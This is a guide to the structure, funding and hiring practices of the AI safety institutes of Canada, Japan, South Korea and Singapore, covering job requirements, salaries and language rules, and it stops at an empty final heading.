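# Working at the national AI safety institutes of Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore

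## What the four institutes are and who runs them

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a public technical body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI for a government. The idea dates from the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. The UK founded its institute that month, the US and Japan followed in February 2024, and Canada, South Korea and Singapore had institutes by the end of that year.

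Their staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model or system can do or how safely it behaves. They also write guidance to help companies run their own tests, advise ministries on technical questions, and compare methods with counterparts abroad, mostly through a network of ten members. The institutes differ in which risks they cover. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge of the Canadian institute, lists both fraud and impersonation using synthetic content and systems that could escape human oversight on its page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), from the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency. J-AISI's recent publications include a guidebook on data quality and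 a manual for firms that appoint a chief AI officer, neither of which focuses on catastrophic risk.

None of the four is a regulator. The Canadian institute exists to fund research and inform policy and has no regulatory authority, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Canada also had no general AI statute to enforce when Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, testified in February 2026, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). J-AISI comes a little closer to enforcement because it plans to give technical support when the government investigates matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement under Article 16 of Japan's 2025 AI Act.

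*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, sorts the world's institutes by strategy. It groups the UK and the US as governments that build their own capacity to evaluate models, and Singapore, Canada and Korea as countries that rely on open-source tools and the research community. Japan intends to mix the two approaches, with companies and government developing benchmarks together and a government body able to run them. The grouping is crude, but it fits what the Canadian and Singaporean bodies publish about themselves. It matters to job-seekers because much of the technical work in those two countries happens outside government offices.

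"CAISI" can refer to two different bodies. In Canadian documents it is the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. Since June 2025 it has also been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name of the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. J-AISI means the US body when it compares its size with that of "CAISI". The "CAISI Research Program" is Canadian.

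| Institute | Set up | Host body | Government oversight | Money | Latest headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian CAISI | 12 November 2024 | ISED, with research through CIFAR and the National Research Council | ISED | C$50m over five years (2024 budget); a further C$50m (June 2026) | Not stated |
| J-AISI | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry; Digital Agency (July 2026) | ¥380m (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget); ¥8.8bn (fiscal 2025 supplementary budget) | 31, including concurrent posts (April 2026) |
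| Korea AISI | 27 November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Ministry of Science and ICT | Not stated | Not stated |
| Singapore AISI | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University (NTU) | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | S$50m for the whole centre, from October 2022 | Not stated |

### Canada

Three organisations have shared the work of the Canadian CAISI from the start. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister's use in Parliament, describes a dedicated office inside the department for policy coordination and international engagement. Two other organisations each run a stream of research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds academics across the country, manages the investigator-led stream under a contribution agreement. Under a memorandum of understanding, the National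 Research Council (NRC), the federal government's own research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses.

The NRC and CIFAR streams differ in who picks the research questions. By late 2025 the NRC stream had 13 projects, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robotic automation and the risks of autonomous agents. In the CIFAR stream, researchers propose the work. CIFAR announced ten one-off "Catalyst" grants in June 2025 and launched two longer collaborations in November, one on synthetic evidence in the justice system and the other on AI models' bias against dialects.

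CIFAR also gets C$27 million, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). The announcement implies that this comes out of the original C$50 million, which would leave about C$23 million for the ISED office and the NRC together. That is less than C$5 million a year, a small budget for in-house testing. The split also means that many of the institute's researchers are university academics with grants, who would not appear in a count of its staff.

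Outside scientists have considerable influence over the agenda. CIFAR named a specialist in machine learning security and a law professor to run its stream (*Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed co-directors of the CAISI Research Program*, 2024). They sit on a research council with nine other members. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded the Montréal institute Mila, chairs the *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, which ISED launched in February 2025 to help set CAISI's priorities. ISED names no director on CAISI's page.

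In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ISED promised C$50 million to expand the institute so that it can track emerging risks, advance technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, told the Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 15 June 2026 that this doubled the institute's budget (*Evidence*, 2026). The Conservative member Raquel Dancho answered that the sum was about 2% of the C$2.3 billion in the strategy, and that the institute was no substitute for spending on cyber-defence. The commitment doesn't specify a spending period, so it is safest to read Solomon's claim as referring to the total budget. Annual spending may not double.

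The institute has kept its name. In October 2026, ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) recommitted the "Canadian AI Safety Institute" to working with its British counterpart.

### Japan

J-AISI has the most complicated structure of the four. Its secretariat sits inside IPA, a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency. (J-AISI's recent English slides also call IPA the "Innovation Platform Agency", which is the same body.) Around the secretariat stand 12 ministries and agencies, from the Ministry of Defense and the National Police Agency to the health and agriculture ministries, and five related organisations. IPA is itself one of the five. The others are national research bodies:

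- the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT)
- RIKEN, a large natural-science institute
- the National Institute of Informatics (NII)
- the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST)

Two committees coordinate J-AISI's work. Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), in slides dated 1 July, describes a council led by the Cabinet Office, which reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under J-AISI's director, which assesses projects. In its March 2026 report, J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" whose many members work under different information-management rules, and concedes that its layers of governance make it difficult to respond quickly.

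Akiko Murakami has been executive director since the institute opened, and is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings. In July 2026 she had three deputies: Satoshi Sekine, Kenji Hiramoto and Suguru Nishimura, who is also secretary general. In March 2026 the secretariat had six teams, for strategy and planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards, and utilisation. By July it had three, for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. J-AISI gave no reason for the change in the slides, though having a team with "evaluation" in its name fits the government's wish for more in-house testing.

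That wish comes from an April 2026 assessment by Japan's Cabinet Office, which judged that J-AISI lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and that it had failed to become a command centre for the national laboratories, which have much of the expertise. One of the Cabinet Office's examples is a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, which NII built and J-AISI supplied to other countries under its own name. Another is an automated testing tool, which J-AISI commissioned from NEC and other contractors. This is very likely the working open-source evaluation environment that J-AISI published and lists among its main achievements of 2025. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, which had left J-AISI mainly writing guides for companies.

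#### How many people work there, and the plan to double them

Published counts of J-AISI's staff differ. Its recruitment guide of December 2025 gave 35 people, 20 of them full-time. Its March 2026 report gave "approximately 30", including part-time staff. The Cabinet Office's April paper gave 31, including people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN. These figures may be consistent, since they have different dates, one is rounded, and an institute that borrows people from its partners can count its staff in more than one way. The number of full-time staff is probably the most useful guide to how much work the institute can do.

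J-AISI is small by any of these counts. Its comparison lists about 60 staff at the US institute and about 200 at the British one. The Cabinet Office gives the same figure for Britain but only about 30 for the US, with a target of 80. It labels the US figure as information from 2024, so J-AISI's number is likely better.

The government decided to change this in December 2025. On the 19th, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for an increase from 30 staff to 60, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, on a par with Britain. On the 23rd, the cabinet adopted the smaller goal in its Basic Plan for Artificial Intelligence, which calls for roughly doubling the staff immediately. The Cabinet Office's roadmap then set targets of 60 people for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. The roadmap gives no date for reaching 200, and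 Britain is meanwhile aiming for 300.

The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget set aside ¥8.8 billion for strengthening J-AISI, about 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million. Some of this pays for work outside the institute. AIST, for example, is to do commissioned research on the safety of robots that work alongside people.

Staffing is growing more slowly. In mid-February 2026 the government began asking ministries to lend staff, and by April it was planning for 13 secondees to arrive between April and July. Even if all 13 were added to the existing 31 staff, J-AISI would have 44 people and need 16 more to reach 60. The July slides show the new team structure but no headcount, so the last firm figure is 31, from April, and it is unclear whether J-AISI is on course to reach 60 by March 2027.

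The ruling party also wants the Cabinet Office, which steers AI policy, to jointly supervise J-AISI's work and share in its regular funding. That requires a change in the law. In July 2026 the slides still named only the economy ministry and the Digital Agency as supervisors.

### South Korea

Korea AISI is a unit of ETRI, a large public research institute, and answers to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry opened it on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its purpose is to respond to risks from AI's technical limitations, misuse and loss of control, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. ("AI Safety Research Institute" is another translation of the same Korean name.) At the opening, the first director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute would also help Korean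 AI companies reduce the risks that make them less competitive abroad. This commercial aim gives the institute a reason to help companies more than examine them.

On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum of understanding that created the Republic of Korea AI Safety Consortium. They agreed to cooperate on policy research, evaluation, and R&D, including frameworks for AI safety and responses to international norms. The memorandum gives the institute contacts and possible partners for tests, but not the use of the members' staff.

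The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* chart shows three main sections and a research support section. The policy and international collaboration section studies AI safety policy, works with institutes abroad and deals with AI risks to national security. The framework section identifies and classifies risks, runs evaluations and builds the infrastructure for them. The research section covers fundamental work on AI and its safety. Specialists in evaluation would therefore join a different section from specialists in long-range research. The chart includes the director's position but gives no name or staff numbers.

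Korea has also written the institute into law. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. It assigns the institute tasks such as analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. The ministry, not the institute, enforces the duties that the Act places on AI companies.

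### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing national research centre at NTU. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, the responsible government agency is IMDA, the statutory board that oversees the country's digital economy. IMDA develops baseline policy and represents the institute to other governments, while the Digital Trust Centre leads the technical work with IMDA as its partner, so someone who wants to build tests would look first to the university, and someone who wants to negotiate with foreign institutes would look to IMDA.

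In its technical work, the institute mainly tests whether models stay safe and reliable in languages other than English and in different cultural settings, and whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, have faults such as leaking data during routine work. It also studies AI's effects on people, including emotional dependency and the habit of letting AI do their thinking.

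The National Research Foundation and IMDA granted Singapore's Digital Trust Centre S$50 million from 1 October 2022, more than a year before any country had an AI safety institute. The grant pays for all of the centre's work on "trust technologies", which includes a testing environment for businesses that want to share data and a programme to train 100 research and development specialists, as well as AI safety. The institute's page does not list how much of the grant goes to AI safety or how many staff the institute has.

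As in Canada, institutions other than the host do much of the research. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page lists six projects relevant to the institute, on topics such as reducing hallucination in generative models and testing AI for prejudice. NTU runs three. A*STAR, the government's science and technology research agency, runs two, and the National University of Singapore runs one.

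## Getting hired in Canada and Japan

In both countries, several organisations share the institute's work, and each hires on its own terms. Applicants have to choose an employer first, because the employer largely determines the pay, the languages required and whether someone without a university post can apply.

### Canada

Someone who wants to work on the Canadian CAISI's programme can look for a federal job in its office at ISED, join the NRC, or do university research with money from CIFAR.

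The ISED office is the hardest of these to plan for because there appears to be no public advertisement for a post there, so its pay and entry requirements are unknown. Given the office's role, its jobs are probably in policy and coordination, not testing. Federal departments normally advertise on the government's GC Jobs site. The manager of each post decides whether it needs English, French or both, according to the Government of Canada's *Language requirements for candidates* (2020).

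The NRC has advertised more openly. In spring 2026 it was recruiting for a new AI Safety Lab, funded by the Canadian CAISI, that will run safety evaluations on the most advanced models. The lab would give Canada some of the in-house testing capacity its institute has largely lacked.

#### The AI Safety Lab Lead

National Research Council Canada (NRC) advertised a permanent job in Ottawa, *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, with limited telework. The advertisement closed on 8 June 2026. The lead sets up the lab, manages its team of specialists, and builds the computing infrastructure for evaluations. The lead also designs and runs the evaluations with researchers from the NRC and its partners, writes reproducible protocols, develops new benchmarks, and turns the results into tools or advice for policymakers.

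A candidate had to meet these criteria:

1. **Education:** a master's degree in statistics, data science, computer science, engineering or a closely related field. The NRC could also accept a bachelor's degree with at least two years of directly relevant work in applied AI or AI evaluation.
2. **Essential experience, all five items:** leading a technical team, and evaluating, benchmarking or red-teaming AI (trying deliberately to make it fail), both within the last three years; managing AI or data projects for government or industry clients; building Python tools for machine learning; and writing up experimental results.
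3. **Specialised experience, at least two of six items:** red-teaming workflows, computing clusters, experiment-tracking software, benchmark datasets, turning research into tools or policy advice, and joint projects with researchers or foreign partners.
4. **Background check:** "reliability status", for which the government verifies five years of personal history.
5. **Languages:** English and French, at levels explained below.

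The application has to show that the candidate meets the education and experience criteria. National Research Council Canada's *Job poster terminology* specifies that candidates show this in the résumé and cover letter, so it makes sense to address the criteria one by one there. A selection panel then scores the remaining candidates against answers set in advance, using methods such as interviews, tests, simulations and references.

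The NRC prefers qualified Canadian citizens and permanent residents, but foreigners can still be hired. It also generally prefers its existing employees to outsiders, and may give priority to women, Indigenous people, people with disabilities and racialised people.

The advertised salary was C$119,688 to C$168,192, which covers the third and fourth levels of a five-level scale. The NRC sets the actual salary after reviewing the candidate's past work, and can go above or below that range.

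#### An evaluator who speaks no French

The advertisement's language requirement is "Bilingual Imperative CBC/CBC". An English-speaking evaluator who speaks no French would not meet it, even if they had led a red team for several years and met every technical criterion.

The three letters give the levels for reading, writing and speaking, in that order. C is the highest ordinary level, B is intermediate and A is the minimum. Outside Quebec, the letters before the slash apply to English and those after it to French. Our evaluator therefore needs a C in reading French, a B in writing and a C in speaking.

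These levels are demanding. Under the Government of Canada's *Qualification Standards in Relation to Official Languages*, a person at level C can read research reports, contracts and laws, and can discuss complex or sensitive matters aloud, including hypothetical questions. Level B in writing is easier, requiring the person to write short factual texts, with some mistakes allowed. The standards formally bind a group of federal institutions defined by statute, but the NRC uses the same letters with the same meanings.

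"Imperative" means that the candidate must reach these levels before the NRC appoints them. For a "non-imperative" post, the NRC could appoint someone who then had up to two years of language training. A high technical score won't make up for failing the French requirement. The evaluator is starting with no French and is very unlikely to reach level C in speech before a competition ends, so applying would almost certainly be a waste of time.

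The requirement probably comes from the job's management duties. Since 20 June 2025, anyone newly appointed to a bilingual post that supervises staff in a bilingual region has needed CBC or an equivalent, according to the Treasury Board's *Linguistic requirements for bilingual supervisory positions of employees in bilingual regions* (2025), published on the government wiki GCcollab. Ottawa is in such a region. An English speaker will probably face the same obstacle in most other federal management jobs there, including at ISED.

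For highly specialised jobs with very few bilingual candidates, a manager may recruit on a non-imperative basis, but has to justify it and arrange for someone else to cover the bilingual duties in the meantime. This exception could matter for the lab, because National Research Council Canada's *All Jobs* listed an AI Safety Lab Lead again on 11 November 2026, and the first competition may have failed to fill the post. The new listing is marked "Bilingual", which doesn't show whether the requirement is still imperative. The evaluator should check the full advertisement or ask the NRC's hiring team before ruling out the job.

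#### The English-only post in the same lab

National Research Council Canada's *AI Evaluation Specialist (CS-2)* job was a better option for the evaluator. It closed on 2 June 2026, and the only language it required was English. The specialist works under the lab lead, maintains the infrastructure, and sets up and monitors large evaluations of models and AI agents. The NRC asked for a university degree in computing or a related field, or a college diploma with significant directly related experience. The same background check and preference for citizens and permanent residents applied.

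The job pays C$86,503 to C$108,068. The lead's salary starts C$11,620 above the top of that range, so someone who has the experience to run the lab but lacks French would earn at least that much less.

A candidate who meets the technical criteria for the senior job, the lead, may not meet those for the junior one, the specialist. The specialist must have worked with high-performance computing clusters and with containers, which package software so that it runs the same way on different machines. For the lead, experience with clusters was one of the six optional items, and containers did not appear among the experience criteria. An evaluator who mainly designs tests could lack the experience required of the specialist.

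Under both advertisements, the NRC could keep a list of qualified candidates for similar posts for a year. People who did well in the summer of 2026 might get an offer without a new competition. Everyone else has to wait for another advertisement. The NRC's general Research Associate Program and Student Employment Program were also on its November list, though neither is specific to AI safety. Secondment, in which an employer lends an employee for a fixed time, is possible at the NRC only when the advertisement offers it, and the two advertisements did not.

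#### Research with CIFAR money

CIFAR funds research projects, so its grants mainly suit people who already have a university post. *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a CIFAR call for proposals open from 3 October to 14 November, allowed one or two lead researchers per project, all with a faculty affiliation at a Canadian university. The main lead researcher had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. CIFAR offered up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years and expected to fund at most six projects.

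Applicants uploaded a project description of up to seven pages, a budget and CVs to CIFAR's online portal. Potential impact on society counted for 35% of the score, and originality and significance for 25%. The applicants' research record counted for only 15%, which gives a junior academic with a good idea a reasonable chance.

People without faculty posts can work on a project funded by someone else's grant. The grant can pay for students, technicians and other researchers, and CIFAR helps project leaders recruit postdoctoral fellows. There are few such jobs, because C$70,000 would cover roughly one postdoc and little else. CIFAR announces the projects it funds, as in Brooks's *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (2025), so a student or postdoc can write to the academics who lead them. The employer would normally be the university.

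CIFAR gives larger grants for technical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It gave four projects C$165,000 each for one year, with computing resources and a possible second year, as part of an international coalition led by the UK's institute (CIFAR, 2026). A year earlier, according to Research Money, the programme's directors had planned to concentrate on current and emerging risks, not on the existential risk from AI far more intelligent than people. The alignment grants suggest that the programme's scope has widened since then.

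Specialists in industry or government can join a "Solution Network", a team of up to six people who develop a practical tool or method, but CIFAR pays them no stipend. At least one member must belong to one of Canada's three national AI institutes. Memorial University's *Call for Solution Networks* (2026) gave a deadline of 21 April 2026. One of its two topics, synthetic content, is close to that of a network CIFAR had already launched, so the listing may repeat an older call. Applicants may want to check the current terms with CIFAR.

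### Japan

J-AISI recruits engineers, but also many people whose main skill is writing guidance or getting organisations to agree. J-AISI's recruitment guide of December 2025 describes seven teams:

| Team | Main work | Backgrounds sought |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and planning | Priorities, budgets, liaison with ministries | Current or former officials, consultants, planners from international or industry bodies |
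| Frameworks | Guidelines for companies and other users of AI | Corporate AI governance staff, consultants, people from industry or standards bodies |
| Technology | Evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming guides | Engineers at AI companies, AI researchers, security or evaluation practitioners |
| Utilisation | Trials in fields such as healthcare and robotics; data quality | Company staff who apply AI, applied researchers, managers of cross-industry trials |
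| Security | Research on attacks, tests for vulnerabilities | Security engineers, analysts and researchers; risk consultants |
| Standards | International standards and certification | Standards specialists, certification and testing staff, corporate quality managers |
| International | Cooperation with foreign institutes | People with experience of international projects or external relations |

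J-AISI has since reduced its teams to three, so the table is a better guide to the kinds of people the institute wants than to its current structure. An evaluator applying now would look first at the evaluation and research team.

Every recruit should have a basic knowledge of AI, digital technology, risk management and security, and be able to write clear documents. The guideline for English is a TOEIC score of at least 730, out of 990 on the usual listening and reading version. J-AISI explains that candidates should at least not find reading English a burden. All the teams do some international work, but the amount each person does depends on their role.

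J-AISI's hires become employees of IPA, its host body. They normally work in the office but can telework when their duties or personal circumstances call for it. The guide includes no application form or closing date, so candidates should watch IPA's vacancies as well as J-AISI's.

#### Secondment and other ways to take part

A company can second an employee to J-AISI under a contract with IPA. Secondment is usually full-time, and full-time secondees are core members of the staff. They return to their company one day a month to report back and find out what it needs. Highly specialised people can instead come two or three days a week.

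IPA pays the home company a salary set by IPA's own rules, and the company presumably keeps paying its employee as usual. If the company's salaries are higher than IPA's, it will probably have to cover the difference, and it is worth settling this before anyone signs.

J-AISI also appoints individual experts and pays them by the hour. Its working groups, on subjects such as robotics and data quality, are open to unpaid volunteers. These arrangements suit someone who wants to contribute without leaving a job, but neither replaces a salary.

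#### Conflicts of interest

A secondee's company may bid for any J-AISI work except work that the secondee is responsible for there. For example, if an engineer from a software firm helps to run J-AISI's evaluation tool, the firm can't compete for the contract to extend that tool, but it could compete for a data quality contract that doesn't involve the engineer. The same limit applies to people who hold a second post or work at J-AISI as a side job.

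This is a narrow rule for such a small office, where colleagues are likely to hear about each other's projects. J-AISI also tells companies that secondment lets them get recent information, within the limits of confidentiality, and propose public infrastructure they would like, though J-AISI decides whether to act on the proposals. The guide contains no rule on whether secondees may evaluate their own company's models, and no waiting period before they return to work on related products. IPA may have such rules elsewhere. A prospective secondee should ask about both, particularly if the home company develops AI models.

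#### Fixed-term specialists

Since 3 March 2026, IPA has had a separate employment category for senior AI specialists at J-AISI. IPA's *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構特定任期付職員（AIセーフティ・インスティテュート専門職）に関する規程* (2026), the regulation that created the category, covers people with advanced expertise in AI who also take on management responsibilities.

The term can be up to five years. IPA can renew a shorter contract, but only until five years after the person started, and not beyond the financial year in which they turn 65. There are seven annual salaries:

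| Step | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| 1 | ¥9,000,000 |
| 2 | ¥10,020,000 |
| 3 | ¥12,000,000 |
| 4 | ¥13,200,000 |
| 5 | ¥15,300,000 |
| 6 | ¥17,700,000 |
| 7 | ¥20,550,000 |

The step depends on the work, and IPA's president can set a different salary in special circumstances. Part-time specialists negotiate from the same scale. Specialists get some allowances, such as commuting costs, but not a retirement allowance, the lump sum that many Japanese employers pay departing staff. Its absence matters when comparing an offer with a permanent job.

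#### Posts at NICT

The partner laboratories also hire for related work. NICT, the national communications research institute, has a centre for AI security whose jobs are more clearly technical than many of J-AISI's. NICT's *Fixed Term Researcher*, an advertisement in English, is for one post in Tokyo studying software vulnerabilities and the security of AI models. The post requires a doctorate or equivalent achievements, and a strong publication record. The basic salary is ¥541,000 to ¥558,000 a month, or about ¥6.5 million to ¥6.7 million a year. The lowest salary step for IPA's specialists is about a third higher, but those jobs are more senior.

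A second research post, as a fixed-term researcher (*有期研究員*) at NICT, is open to people with a master's degree and pays ¥515,000 to ¥534,000 a month. It still requires good publications on AI security and the ability to discuss technical matters in English.

Engineers need neither a doctorate nor publications. NICT's *有期研究技術員* advertises two jobs testing the security of software and AI systems, for people with experience of Python and Linux. A third engineering job is building and running the infrastructure for evaluations. These engineers must devote themselves to their assigned duties, whereas the researchers can apply for their own grants. Students can look for research assistant posts. NICT's *リサーチアシスタント* advertised three in the 2025 financial year, at ¥10,530 a day for undergraduates and up to ¥15,090 for doctoral students.

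The two research contracts and at least one of the engineering contracts initially run to March 2027 and can be renewed for up to five years in total. NICT, not J-AISI, would employ the successful applicants, who might have little to do with J-AISI day to day.

#### Japanese and nationality

J-AISI's guide sets no minimum level of Japanese, most likely because J-AISI assumes applicants are fluent. The guide and IPA's employment rules are in Japanese, and the work includes drafting guidelines for Japanese companies and negotiating with ministries. Someone who can't read and write professional Japanese has little chance of a regular job in the secretariat. J-AISI might be more flexible about language for hourly expert roles.

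NICT's research post is more promising for applicants who don't speak Japanese, because its advertisement is in English and does not mention Japanese. The engineering advertisements are in Japanese and the duties include writing technical reports, so those jobs probably require the language.

None of these documents contains a nationality requirement. IPA's employees are not legally national civil servants, so the restrictions on foreigners in the civil service should not apply to them directly. A foreign applicant would still need a visa that permits the work, and should ask whether a particular job involves sensitive government information.

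#### Why J-AISI finds it hard to recruit

In its March 2026 report, the Japan AI Safety Institute says it struggles to hire because AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and limits on public-sector pay make this worse. The specialist salaries, which reach ¥20.55 million with room for exceptions, are the most direct response. IPA can offer them without changing the pay of its permanent staff because the jobs are fixed-term. But J-AISI published the report four weeks after the new rules took effect, so it evidently did not consider the problem solved.

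Secondment also lets J-AISI borrow people who would not resign from a company to join a public agency. But these people eventually leave and take their experience with them, and some have an employer with an interest in J-AISI's decisions.

Neither measure does much to speed up decisions, which are slow because of J-AISI's layered governance. Having fewer teams may simplify work inside the secretariat, but a new recruit, even a well-paid one, will probably still spend a good deal of time getting ministries and partner organisations to agree.

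## Getting hired in Korea and Singapore

Korea AISI and the Singapore AISI are both part of research organisations, which do the hiring. The jobs therefore have academic titles and, in Korea, a formal publication requirement. Vacancies are hard to spot because an advertisement may describe a research topic without mentioning the safety institute.

### South Korea

On the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page, the institute describes the people it wants and refers them to ETRI's recruitment site. It doesn't divide its criteria among its three main sections, but most of them have an obvious home:

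| Section | Experience that fits |
|---|---|
| Policy and international collaboration | Writing policies and guidelines for safer AI; research on AI ethics and international guidelines |
| Framework | Benchmarking large language models; red teaming and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); safety engineering in fields such as nuclear systems and healthcare |
| Research | Machine learning, optimisation, generative models, reinforcement learning |

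The institute also wants English good enough for technical discussions, which probably matters most in the policy section because that section works with institutes abroad.

The list looks a little dated. Its examples of the "latest" techniques are chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Both have been standard for years. The list also omits AI agents, but Korea AISI has since tested agents for data leaks with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, so experience with agents is worth mentioning in an application.

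#### The publication rule

ETRI decides who is eligible. Its rules appear in detail in ETRI's *2022년 2차 정규직 및 실무직 공개채용* (2022), a notice for up to 37 posts, though some may have changed since. For a general research post, ETRI required at least a master's degree and one of these from the previous five years:

- a paper in a journal indexed in SCIE, a large citation database, as first or corresponding author
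- a paper at an international conference on ETRI's approved list, also as first or corresponding author
- a registered international patent

This rule would exclude some of the people Korea AISI says it wants. An engineer with 15 years in nuclear safety may never have published a paper, and a policy specialist may have written mostly government reports. ETRI had no education requirement for technical posts, but the 2022 round had only one. Someone in this position should ask ETRI about other kinds of contract before applying.

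#### Finding the right vacancy

ETRI recruits permanent staff in rounds and lists each post under a research theme, with its duties, workplace and relevant degree subjects. The theme names can be misleading. For example, *2023년 2차 정규직 및 실무직 공개채용 모집분야* (2023), ETRI's list for one round, includes posts in computer vision and speech recognition under the heading 초지능 ("superintelligence").

The job's location is a better clue, because ETRI's headquarters are in Daejeon while Korea AISI is in Pangyo, part of the city of Seongnam. A post in Pangyo that involves evaluating AI may belong to the institute, and applicants can ask ETRI's recruiters to confirm.

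ResumeGeni's *How to Apply to ETRI (Electronics and Telecom Research Institute)* (2026) reports that ETRI has 2,000 to 2,500 staff and planned 164 permanent hires for 2026, 125 of them researchers. ResumeGeni is a commercial job-advice site, so its figures are worth checking on ALIO, the government's disclosure site for public institutions. If ETRI divided the new posts in proportion to unit size, a unit of 30 people would get about two, although a young unit might get more.

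ResumeGeni also reports that the first round for 2026 took applications from late August to mid-September 2025. The second rounds of 2022 and 2023 opened around March. If ETRI follows this pattern, the next chance to apply will probably be in spring 2027.

In 2022, applicants could apply for only one ETRI post per round, but they could also apply for research posts at other government institutes in the same joint recruitment.

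#### Screening and interviews

In 2022, candidates for research posts went through document screening, a technical interview with a presentation, and a final interview. At each stage, ETRI dropped the highest and lowest of the assessors' scores and averaged the rest. Candidates needed an average of at least 70 out of 100 and had to rank high enough among the applicants for their post. For a single vacancy, at most five people got a technical interview and at most two reached the final interview. ETRI could also leave a post unfilled.

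Applications closed on 18 March, final interviews were in early June, and the planned start date was 1 July. Some recruits then had a three-month probation on normal terms. Applicants living abroad could do the technical interview by video, but they normally had to attend the final interview in Daejeon and received some help with travel costs.

#### Blind recruitment

Korean public bodies use "blind recruitment", which hides personal details from the people assessing a candidate. In 2022, ETRI told applicants to cover university names and university email addresses on copies of their papers. Applicants who named a supervisor could be rejected. ResumeGeni advises applicants to put their supervisor and laboratory at the top of the CV, which would have broken ETRI's rules.

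The rule may now be looser for researchers. The science ministry's hiring standards exempt research staff from blind recruitment, according to KERI's *2025년도 제2차 공개경쟁 채용 공고* (2025), a notice from the national electrotechnology institute. KIST, another government laboratory, still applies a version of blind recruitment. Its *Research Scientist (Physical AI)* (2026) advertisement bans photographs and any mention of age, gender, home town or family, but the list does not include universities. ETRI's practice for researchers could have changed in the same way. It is safest to leave out any detail the current notice doesn't ask for.

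#### Nationality, language and military service

ETRI set no nationality condition in its 2022 notice and accepted passports as identification at interviews. Candidates had to pass a background check and have no legal bar to public employment or foreign travel. Foreigners also need a suitable visa. For example, UNIST (2026), a science and technology university, requires foreign researchers to qualify for an E-3 visa or another that permits the work.

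Language is probably the bigger obstacle. KIST recruits only in Korean, and ResumeGeni reports that ETRI's application form and interviews are in Korean too. ResumeGeni suggests that people who don't speak Korean try for a postdoctoral or visiting post, which a researcher at ETRI would have to sponsor. ETRI did accept supporting documents, such as papers, in English in 2022.

To be hired, Korean men who are liable for military service must normally have completed it or have an exemption. The exception is a post for "professional research personnel" (전문연구요원), who do research instead of active service. ETRI offered up to four of these posts in 2022, open to men who could finish the required period by the age of 35. UNIST used the same age limit in 2026.

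#### Student traineeships

Undergraduates in their third year or above can apply for a summer traineeship at ETRI, with no interview. ETRI's *2026년 하계 연구연수생 공개채용* (2026) offered up to 169 places in 110 fields. ETRI's *2026년 하계 연구연수생(청년인턴) 공개채용 모집분야(일반채용)* (2026) lists the laboratory, project and supervisor for each place, so students can tell which team they would join much more easily than applicants for permanent jobs can.

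#### Pay and contracts

General research posts at ETRI are permanent. A fixed-term employee who wants one has to compete in open recruitment and, if successful, starts on the same terms as an outsider.

ETRI gave no salaries in its 2022 notice. According to ResumeGeni, ETRI uses a pay table based on degree, experience and role, and applicants have some room to negotiate their starting step but little else. The "Pay, Benefits, Compensation" section of ETRI's English website is a better place to check.

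In June 2024 the government let public research institutes spend royalties from their technology on staff pay. This effectively removed the salary cap for researchers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, or about 34 billion won a year. Paying 30 people an extra 100 million won a year each would cost 3 billion won, less than a tenth of its yearly royalties. ETRI could therefore probably afford much higher salaries at Korea AISI if it made the institute a priority.

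There is little sign that it has. ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, welcomed the change as a way to attract a leading figure as director. He named Ha Jung-woo, who ran Naver Cloud's AI centre, as a candidate, but the job went to Kim Myung-joo. If ResumeGeni's account is right, ordinary recruits in 2026 were still on the standard pay table.

#### Whether the institute has enough people

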